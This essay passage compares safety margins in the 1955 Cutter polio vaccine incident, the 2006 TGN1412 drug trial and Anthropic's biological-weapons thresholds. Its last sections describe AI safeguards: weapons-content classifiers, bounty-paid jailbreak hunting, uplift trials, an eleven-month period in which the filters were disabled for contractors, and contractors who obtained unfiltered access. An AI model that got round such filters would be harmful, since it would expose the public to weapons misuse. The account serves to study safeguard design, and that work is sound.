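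Other manufacturers' batches support Stanley's view. Live virus had survived the treatment in early lots for the 1954 trial and in 12 of one company's 104 components. In May 1955, two manufacturers reported that, after long runs of good lots, they had trouble getting consistent results. The Public Health Service concluded that live virus had "not infrequently" turned up after the treatment should have been complete.

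But children who received other companies' vaccine did much better, which is hard to explain if the procedure was the only problem. Lilly supplied about 2.5 million people, of whom 29 developed polio within a month, roughly the number expected by chance. At Cutter's rate, there would have been more than 400. Parke-Davis and Pitman-Moore also had no clear excess. Wyeth may have had one, with 11 cases among children at school clinics where two were expected. A single lot was suspected, but laboratories tested it extensively and never found live virus.

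There is less agreement about what Cutter did wrong. PharmaLive says that the company did not follow Salk's instructions on temperature, acidity and the amount of formaldehyde. According to Time's *Cutter Verdict*, the government's 1955 investigation could not find the exact cause, but blamed "inadequate inactivation" and "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own tests. It found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. Offit, a doctor who wrote a book about the incident, blames poor filtration, which left cell debris that protected the virus from formaldehyde.

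If Offit is right, Salk and Stanley were each partly right, because the line would be straight in well-filtered fluid but would flatten in badly filtered fluid. Nobody could tell the two apart in the first three days. This would also fit the variation within Cutter's own factory, where two of eight production batches accounted for about four-fifths of the cases that investigators could trace to a batch. Most likely, every manufacturer inherited an unreliable procedure, and Cutter was worse than most at carrying it out or at catching its failures.

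The jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent. It still awarded the families $147,300, because the judge had told jurors that selling a vaccine carried an implied warranty of safety. A company could therefore have to pay for harm its vaccine caused even if it had followed the accepted standard.

### Copying a rule without its checks

The government's written standards came largely from Salk's experience of making experimental vaccine in a laboratory. A manufacturer could copy the strains, temperature and treatment time from them, but not Salk's familiarity with the process. By April 1955, nobody required the independent tests that had caught bad batches in 1954.

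Lilly and Parke-Davis, the two companies that supplied the trial, had more than the written procedure to work from. They had been making experimental vaccine with Salk since the autumn of 1953, several months before the Foundation sent the standards to other companies. Cutter and Wyeth, the only manufacturers whose vaccine came under serious suspicion, both started later. Pitman-Moore also started later but had no apparent problem, and five companies are too few to prove that working with Salk made the difference. Still, the trial had tested the procedure together with the people and checks involved, and the government treated its success as evidence for the procedure alone.

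The corrections restored many of the missing checks. By 26 May, less than a month after the recall, the government had issued stricter requirements. Cornfield and colleagues describe rules that required manufacturers to test each single-strain component twice, three days apart, using 500 cc each time, and then to test 1,500 cc of the combined vaccine. A new expert committee reviewed every lot and considered the factory's whole record, and the government stationed a scientist at each of the six manufacturers. A national surveillance unit tracked cases by lot number so that it could trace even a few illnesses in different states to a common source.

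These measures slowed vaccination. Time reported that 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by about the end of August, instead of the planned 20 million. But manufacturers released 37.5 million cc under the new rules by the end of 1955, and nobody linked any of it to a case of polio. The improvement can't be credited to testing alone, because the manufacturers were also improving their production.

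### How many live doses were acceptable

Salk had aimed for no live virus. Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that no test could guarantee this, so somebody had to choose a maximum. They suggested a way to enforce one. If a company tests 4,500 cc of every lot and finds no live virus in 20 lots in a row, there is about 99% confidence that no more than five doses in 100,000 contain live virus.

To judge whether five was low enough, they compared the cases the vaccine might cause with the cases it would prevent, pessimistically assuming that every live dose would cause a case. In 1954 about 50 in 100,000 children aged five to nine in the trial areas developed paralytic polio, and the vaccine prevented at least half of such cases. A vaccine with 25 live doses per 100,000 might therefore cause as many cases in a year as it prevented.

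A child's risk of catching polio by the age of 24 was much higher, about 800 in 100,000. This figure could justify a looser limit if the vaccine gave lifelong protection. The statisticians doubted that any community would, or should, accept more polio this year in return for less later. They also noted that the government had withdrawn Cutter's vaccine after six cases in about 400,000 vaccinations, or 1.5 per 100,000. They could use the natural rate of polio as an external reference, as the Army's nuclear planners had used natural disasters, but the public evidently tolerated far less harm from a vaccine than from the disease.

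### A contaminant in every manufacturer's raw material

Stricter tests for poliovirus did not protect anyone from SV40, a different virus carried by some of the monkeys whose kidney cells were used to make the vaccine. Scientists had not yet discovered SV40 when the vaccine went on sale, and it contaminated polio vaccine in the United States and other countries between 1955 and 1961. Formaldehyde did not reliably destroy it, so it got into Salk's vaccine. It also got into the later live vaccine developed by Salk's rival Albert Sabin.

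The SV40 contamination was a different kind of inherited error, because a company could follow every instruction and still pass on the virus. Investigators had identified Cutter's vaccine as the faulty one within days by comparing it with other companies' products. The same comparison helped little with SV40 because all the manufacturers used monkey cells.

SV40 can cause cancer in animals. Scientists think the contaminated vaccine is unlikely to have caused cancer in people, and there are no known human cases. But the surveillance unit set up in 1955 would not have noticed such cancers, because its staff were looking for polio within weeks of an injection, and a cancer might have taken decades to appear.

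## The first human dose of a new kind of drug: TGN1412 in 2006

Drug companies test new drugs on rats, mice, dogs and monkeys to estimate how much a person can safely take. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London each received a dose of an experimental drug called TGN1412. Relative to body weight, the dose was one five-hundredth of one that had not harmed monkeys. Within about 16 hours, all six men were in intensive care.

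### From an animal dose to a human dose

Nobody has human data on a drug that no human has taken, but companies face this problem so often that regulators have made the solution routine. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out the usual steps:

1. Find the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harmful effects in animals. Toxicologists call this the no observed adverse effect level.
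2. Convert it to a human equivalent dose. Small animals usually tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so for most drugs the FDA scales doses by body surface area.
3. Use the species that gives the lowest human dose, unless another species is known to be a better guide to people.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally at least 10.

As formulas:

human equivalent dose = animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

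maximum starting dose = human equivalent dose ÷ safety factor

Suppose rats tolerate 62 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). The FDA's standard conversion for rats is to divide by 6.2, which gives a human equivalent of 10 mg/kg. Dividing that by a safety factor of 10 gives a maximum dose of 1 mg/kg for the first volunteer.

The FDA advised a larger safety factor if the harm in animals was irreversible or came without warning signs, if the drug acted on a target that no drug had been tested on in people, or if animal tests were a poor guide to its effects in people. It left the size of the increase to the evaluator's judgement.

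### Where the factors of 10 and 100 came from

Explicit safety factors in toxicology date from the 1950s. According to *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia article, the FDA toxicologists Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh proposed in 1954 that the acceptable daily intake of a food additive should be a hundredth of the dose that did no harm to animals. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as 10 × 10, with one factor for differences between animals and people and another for differences among people, but this explanation came after the number was chosen.

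The factor of 10 for a first drug dose has no clearer derivation. The FDA calls it "a historically accepted value" and says it has to cover the possibility that people are more sensitive than animals or absorb the drug differently, as well as symptoms, such as headaches, that animals can't report. No calculation shows that 10 is enough to cover all of this. If three unrelated differences each made people three times as sensitive as the test animal, people would be 27 times as sensitive overall.

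The conversion between species had better evidence behind it. Studies in 1966 and 1970 found that the highest tolerable doses of cancer drugs in animals and people roughly matched when scaled by body surface area. Later analyses of the same drugs found that a slightly different power of body weight fitted better, but the FDA kept surface area because it gives lower starting doses. Most of those drugs poison dividing cells in any mammal, so the results are weak evidence about how to convert doses of a protein designed to act on one human molecule.

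The method's good safety record also came mainly from conventional chemical drugs. After the London trial, the British medicines regulator counted 40 first human trials of monoclonal antibodies, TGN1412's class of drug, among its approvals since May 2004. Even if none of the 40 had caused a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions in such trials could still have been as high as 7%.

A safety factor provides a safety margin without defining the maximum acceptable risk to a volunteer. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) called for public debate about that maximum, half a century after toxicologists began using safety factors.

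### The TGN1412 calculation

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a protein made in identical copies that attaches to one kind of molecule. Its target was CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need a signal through another receptor before they act, but TGN1412 could activate them without that signal. Its German developer, TeGenero, expected from rodent studies that the drug would mainly multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. The company hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

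Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, set out how the monkey data led to the human dose:

| Step | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose with no observed harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent, dividing by 3.1 | 16 |
| After the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| Dose TeGenero chose | 0.1 |

TeGenero's total safety factor was therefore 160, and a man weighing 70 kg would receive 7 mg instead of the 112 mg that the standard method allowed. The dose was even further below the maximum under another FDA rule, which scales doses of very large proteins directly by body weight. TGN1412 was large enough to qualify, so the maximum would have been 5 mg/kg, 50 times the dose TeGenero chose.

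Sims also noted that nobody had adjusted the calculation for the possibility that the drug was more potent in people than in monkeys.

### Eight volunteers in 70 minutes

Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, gave the infusions in a unit it rented at Northwick Park Hospital. Six of the eight volunteers received TGN1412 and two received salt water. Parexel started the first infusion at 8:00 and a new one every ten minutes. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

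The hospital doctors who took over the men's care reported in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, typically after an hour. If the first man's headache began after an hour, the last of the six men was just then getting the drug.

The men had a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use to signal one another. The median level of one of these proteins rose more than 600-fold in the first hour. A blood test could have revealed this, but under the trial's plan samples went to an outside laboratory, and the results came too late to help.

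The men developed fever, vomiting and low blood pressure. Twelve hours after the infusion, one could no longer get enough oxygen and went onto a ventilator. The doctors feared the others would deteriorate in the same way and moved them all to intensive care. All six had lung and kidney damage and needed dialysis, and a second man needed a ventilator. They spent four to 21 days in intensive care. All survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, NZ Herald reported.

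Regulators tested the batch and found no contamination or manufacturing error. Parexel had also followed the approved plan, so the plan itself was at fault.

TeGenero had foreseen this kind of reaction. A letter on its notepaper to the research ethics committee described the risk of a cytokine reaction as low but impossible to exclude completely, and promised close monitoring. As the Royal Statistical Society pointed out, neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned a schedule that would expose everyone before the monitoring could detect a reaction. The assessor called the ratio of benefit to risk "favourable", although healthy volunteers could expect no medical benefit.

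### Why a 500-fold margin failed

In people, much of the cytokine storm came from effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has fought before. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, a review article, explains that scientists did not know in 2006 that these cells lack CD28 in the monkeys TeGenero had used. The drug therefore had nothing to attach to on those cells, and researchers could have given the monkeys far more than 50 mg/kg without learning what it would do to a person.

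A safety factor of 160 protects people only if they are no more than 160 times as sensitive as the animal. If the animal lacks the mechanism that causes the harm, people might be more sensitive by any amount. Sims later estimated that TGN1412 would begin to affect people at about 0.001 mg/kg. TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000 to get from the monkey result to that dose, and nothing in the monkey data suggested such a number.

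The difference between monkey and human cells was unknown, but there were other reasons for caution. In November 2005, a report by the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British scientific body, had warned that most monoclonal antibodies have little effect in the animals used to test their safety. Several of the regulator's staff had contributed to it. The Royal Statistical Society thought the root cause might be TeGenero's failure to investigate the claim that the drug acted mainly on regulatory T cells. The claim was surprising because CD28 is found on most T cells, and the evidence for it came from rodents. The review *TGN1412* adds that the monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, and that there had been too few tests on human cells.

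More tests on human cells might not have been enough, though, because the obvious laboratory test in 2005 could have given a reassuring result. Researchers later reproduced the reaction in human white blood cells, but they used new procedures that first fixed the antibody to a surface. This step may have been needed because activation depends partly on the antibody's other end, which attaches to different cells. *Living in LALA land*, a history of antibody engineering, suggests that scientists underestimated this part of the mechanism even after the trial.

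### Starting from the smallest effect

The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) reports that the group concluded the animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", even though TeGenero had met the regulatory requirements. The regulator had not conceded this in its own final report.

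Duff's group recommended starting instead from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose that researchers expect to have any effect in people, good or bad. A drug industry task force that included Sims had proposed this approach. Sims argued that trials should start with the lowest dose that seems active rather than the highest dose that seems safe.

One way to estimate that dose is to calculate what share of the target molecules the drug will occupy:

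share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + K)

Here K is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied, which for TGN1412 was 1.88 nanomolar (a unit that counts molecules per litre). A 7 mg dose in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar:

18.7 ÷ (18.7 + 1.88) = 91%

Sims's fuller calculation gives a target occupancy of 90%. Later laboratory measurements suggested 45% to 80%, which is still high. High occupancy can be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 switched its target on, and Sims thought less than 10% was more appropriate. A dose of 0.001 mg/kg gives a concentration of 0.187 nanomolar and occupies about 9% of the target.

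Another estimate came from human T cells in a laboratory dish, which began to multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre of the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was developed. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.0036 mg/kg. The estimate was rough because nobody knew whether TGN1412 was more or less potent than the mouse antibody.

| Basis for the starting dose | Dose (mg/kg) | Compared with the dose given |
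|---|---|---|
| Monkey data and a factor of 10 | 1.6 | 16 times higher |
| TeGenero's choice | 0.1 | – |
| Human T cells in the laboratory | 0.0036 | 28 times lower |
| Less than 10% of targets occupied | 0.001 | 100 times lower |

Sims recommended the lowest of these. Duff's group was less specific and said the approach would have made the starting dose at least 20 times lower, according to *Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance*.

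The new method can also fail, because it depends on knowing which molecule the drug acts on and how strongly. A drug with an unknown second target could cause harm at a dose that looks inactive. Sims said that there was no simple algorithm and that each drug needed its own judgement. The main improvement was that researchers now started from evidence of how human cells respond. Developers adopted the method slowly. About 6% of first human trials of antibodies between 1990 and 2007 based the dose on the smallest expected effect, compared with about 32% between 2011 and 2013.

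A low first dose can also only postpone the problem, because a trial has to reach active doses eventually. If Parexel had started at 0.001 mg/kg and doubled the dose each time, the seventh doubling would have passed 0.1 mg/kg. The low start would have protected the volunteers only if someone had checked for early signs of trouble between doses and been ready to stop.

### One person at a time

Duff's group advised giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported. How much this helps depends on two times:

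people exposed before the first sign of harm = 1 + (delay before harm shows ÷ interval between people)

If symptoms appear 60 minutes after an infusion and the infusions start ten minutes apart, seven men will have received one by the time the first man reacts. That matches what happened in London, where six men had received the drug and one had received salt water by 9:00. With two hours between infusions, only one man would have been exposed. A day between them would have been safer, because the first signs of respiratory failure appeared five hours after the infusion, and it took up to 16 hours for all six men to become critically ill.

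Dosing one person first works best when the drug harms everyone who gets it, as TGN1412 did. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of escaping serious harm, and there is a 53% chance that the first six all escape it. The first volunteer must also get the drug rather than a placebo. If two of eight volunteers are randomly assigned a salt water placebo, there is a one in four chance that the first person gets it.

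European regulators adopted the main recommendations. The European Medicines Agency released a draft guideline on first human trials of high-risk drugs in March 2007, a year after the London trial, and the final version later that year.

The new precautions did not prevent the next disaster. In 2016 a company in Rennes, France, was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system. Other drugs that block the same enzyme had already been through several clinical trials, which provided a reassuring external reference. Volunteers took single doses that rose in steps from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Two people in the lowest-dose group took the drug a day before the others, but nobody went first in the later groups. When the trial moved on to repeated daily doses, one volunteer died and four others went to hospital with serious reactions. The safe single doses had shown little about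 the effects of taking the drug every day.

Regulators considered a revision necessary after this death, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. In *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*, Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues (2019) note that the revised guideline covers staggered dosing in repeated-dose trials and limits on total exposure. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017) asks developers to write down, before the trial begins, the largest permitted dose increase between groups, the maximum exposure and the stopping rules (the results that would halt dosing). It adds that developers should not compromise safety for speed or logistical convenience.

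A developer that wants to exceed these limits must submit a formal amendment. This makes it harder to do what NASA did when it raised the permitted running time of the Shuttle's engines to match the point at which cracks had appeared. But a stopping rule depends on the information that reaches the people applying it, so the Royal Statistical Society wanted every plan to state how long laboratory results would take.

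### When harm comes late or can't be undone

Staged exposure works when harm appears before the next person is exposed, but some harm takes much longer than a day to appear. The *TGN1412* review also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that killed five people in a phase 2 trial, the stage after the first safety tests. The liver damage it caused took weeks to appear and kept getting worse after doctors stopped the drug.

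If harm takes ten weeks to show and one new patient starts treatment each day, 71 people will have been exposed before the first falls ill. Waiting ten weeks between patients would avoid this, but starting all the patients in a 15-person trial would then take more than two and a half years. Nobody knows whether ten weeks is long enough until the first person is harmed.

Stopping also doesn't help people who have already been harmed. The European guideline therefore links the size of each dose increase to how reliably doctors can detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. Similarly, the FDA calls for a larger safety factor when harm is irreversible or comes without warning. So when staged exposure gives little warning, developers have to rely more on the calculated margin, which failed for TGN1412. In a drug trial the harm is limited to the volunteers, whereas the virus in Cutter's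 polio vaccine had spread to the families of people who were vaccinated before anyone knew to stop.

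## Anthropic's threshold for help with biological weapons

The danger that an AI model will help someone make biological weapons comes from perhaps one malicious user among millions, so a developer can't test for it by trying the model on one volunteer and waiting for signs of harm. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to adopt a policy for deciding in advance when a model would be too useful to a malicious user.

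### The if-then rule

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed that if a model reached a described level of ability, it would pause further training and release of the model until stronger protections were ready. The rule covered catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

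Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which call for stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. They could sometimes provide information about weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model would need ASL-3 protections once access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse.

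Anthropic took the format of its AI safety levels from the biosafety system, in which microbiologists assign levels to pathogens they can study. The higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built, so Anthropic had nothing comparable to study, and it compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

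Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would measure how much its models increased risk compared with search engines and textbooks, not with other companies' language models. In effect, this ruled out the argument that a model adds little risk because other companies' models already offer similar help.

### Fourfold steps and a sixfold buffer

The policy's numerical margins used effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. For example, using three times the computing power three times as efficiently gives nine times the effective compute. Anthropic was to test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the danger level.

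Suppose that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the warning should come at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units just passes, and the next test comes at 396 units, where the warning finally sounds. The model is then still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level:

smallest remaining margin = buffer ÷ testing interval = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

If the buffer were smaller than the testing interval, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

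The weakness of this scheme is that nobody knew the danger level. Drug developers at least apply their safety factor to a dose they have measured in animals, but Anthropic had no measured level to divide.

In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, and such omissions make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

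In its revised policy of October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further progress would add to a model's abilities. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because preset tests could miss new risks or flag models that were still well short of dangerous, and the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

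The same revision shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required ASL-3 safeguards for a model unless the company could make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. This was stricter than the old rule in cases of doubt. But Anthropic no longer had a number for how far below the threshold a model had to be.

### Claude Opus 4 and the switch to ASL-3

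Within months, the new burden of proof affected the release of Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released the model in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it could no longer rule this out. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic therefore applied them and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It had already begun work on the measures, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

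The most important protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of content about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, ways of getting round the filters, so that it could fix them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run the model without any filters. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed.

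Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks of its filters would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It assumed that a novice would need detailed guidance over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly would be of little use. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that its own testers found.

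The argument depends heavily on the assumption about novices, which Anthropic said it could not be confident about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thinks that a single conversation could help substantially if an attacker is stuck on only one or two problems. Anthropic replies that the filters are meant to block short exchanges too, and that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse.

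### What the tests measured

The evidence about Opus 4 and its successors came from tests of knowledge, longer tasks that the model carried out itself, and trials with people. The February Risk Report compares models that had ASL-3 protections with weaker ones that had only ASL-2:

| Test | Best ASL-2 result | Best ASL-3 result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 40% | 48% | Human experts: 22% |
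| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.89 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.64 | 0.91 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Planning trial with people | 42% | 63% | Without the model: 25% |

Every model beat the experts on the virology questions, so Anthropic could no longer use them to decide which models needed protection and kept them only to follow the trend. The long tasks did separate the models that needed protection from those that didn't, but a model that can complete a task on a computer may be of limited help to a beginner in a laboratory.

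The planning trial came closer to the real question. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic calculated the uplift:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

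Claude Sonnet 4 produced an uplift of 1.70 and Opus 4 an uplift of 2.53. Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold at 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70%.

Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but not clearly. It scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Dividing both ends of that range by the control group's 25% gives an uplift of 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the threshold. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.1, well below the threshold. Allowing for uncertainty in the control group's score would widen both ranges.

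A ratio is also an awkward measure of danger, because it depends on how well people do without help. If the control group had scored 36%, the uplift would have been just under 2.8 even if every participant who used Claude had written a perfect plan. Every participant made at least one critical error, so a high score did not mean a workable plan. A would-be attacker might never notice such an error, or might correct it with a few more weeks of help from the model.

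Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned the models over three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 had improved too little on earlier models to concern them.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable public model in February 2026. Since the release of Opus 4, it had required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater ability, and it saved the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them. This was a sensible way to decide which models to protect, but it meant that the best evidence from human trials about Opus 4.6 came from a model nine months older, and nobody was measuring how far past the threshold the newer models might be.

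### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced a complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it conceded that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Biology was its main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high.

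The February Risk Report gives several reasons why test results don't fully show how dangerous a model is. Nobody knows how skilled the likely attackers are. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the laboratory and can't easily get from written instructions. Because researchers can't ask people to make a real weapon, they have to test them on harmless tasks that need similar skills.

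A wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, is the obvious way to find out how much tacit knowledge matters. Anthropic supported an extensive one and described the results as ambiguous, without giving figures. Part of the difficulty was that by the time a long laboratory study finishes, developers have released more powerful models than the one it tested.

Even a clear result may not settle what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42. Mowshowitz is not alarmed by a figure of that size, because AI speeds up nearly all intellectual work. He would worry about a tenfold acceleration or, above all, about people doing things they couldn't do before. A ratio of average scores can easily hide such new abilities, because the average barely changes if a model enables one person in 100 to succeed and makes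 no difference to the other 99.

Evidence from real misuse is beginning to accumulate. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases show that some people try to misuse the model this way, but not how far they would have got with its help.

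The ambiguity also made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, which Anthropic had hoped to do with evidence that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic could protect its own models because of a suspicion, but that was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

### The two current thresholds

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It has set aside radiological and nuclear weapons for now because the main obstacle to making them is getting the materials, which a model can do little to help with.

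The first threshold concerns weapons that already exist. A model crosses this threshold if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and then use them. In February, Anthropic said its ASL-3 models might meet this description, and it has promised to keep protections at least as strong as the original ASL-3 measures.

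The second threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic first added one of this kind in March 2025, for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. The definition has changed since then, most recently in May 2026:

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
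| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the current wording, a model reaches the threshold only if the team can use it to complete a whole project that would otherwise have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. "Otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023 available, so a rival's newer model doesn't change the comparison.

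The only reason Anthropic gives for the May change is that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". This reason has some merit, because almost any good research tool could be said to help a weapons team significantly. In February, expert testers had found Opus 4.6 useful for working faster and more broadly, but not consistently capable of original ideas. When PhD-level biologists used it to work out a difficult laboratory procedure, their answers contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treated 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the danger.

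The timing of the change invites suspicion, though. Anthropic's next class of models was much more capable, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in August that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The February wording required greater harm, but if the weapons in question were that harmful, the same finding might have meant that the models met the earlier threshold.

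Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to extend ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. It had already done much of this for Fable 5, by having a less capable model handle requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. So the new wording seems to have changed what Anthropic had to declare about Fable 5 more than how the model was protected.

In the August report, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also estimates a 1–10% chance that any one well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups.

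The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz considers even the top too low, given how often states have pursued these weapons and how often pathogens have escaped by accident. It is also unclear what level of risk Anthropic would find unacceptable. Anthropic rates risks as "very low" or "low", and Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates the two.

### Eleven months without filters

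While Anthropic refined its thresholds, one of the safeguards those thresholds had triggered was partly switched off. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but their checks often would not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

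The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the logging, so the staff who look for misuse saw none of the traffic. Anthropic's safety staff could not learn from these conversations, just as government inspectors could not learn from the vaccine batches that Cutter had thrown away.

When Anthropic found the problem, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That is probably right, although the check would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

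The May 2025 decision to protect Opus 4 still looks sound, but the safeguard covered less of the model's use than Anthropic believed. The February Risk Report listed the people with permission to use Claude without filters: up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. It left out the contractors, who outnumbered the first two groups by almost five to one.

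Some invented numbers show why such a gap matters more when the filters are good. Suppose that 5% of all attempts at misuse go through a channel with no filters:

| Attempts the filters stop | Get through with no gap | Get through with the gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 1.45 times |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 6 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 times |

As with model error in a very small risk estimate, nearly all the remaining risk then comes from what nobody thought to check.

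Anthropic drew much the same lesson. It said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar undetected problems, and it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It had already found another problem in April 2026, when an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

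### Retreat or false precision

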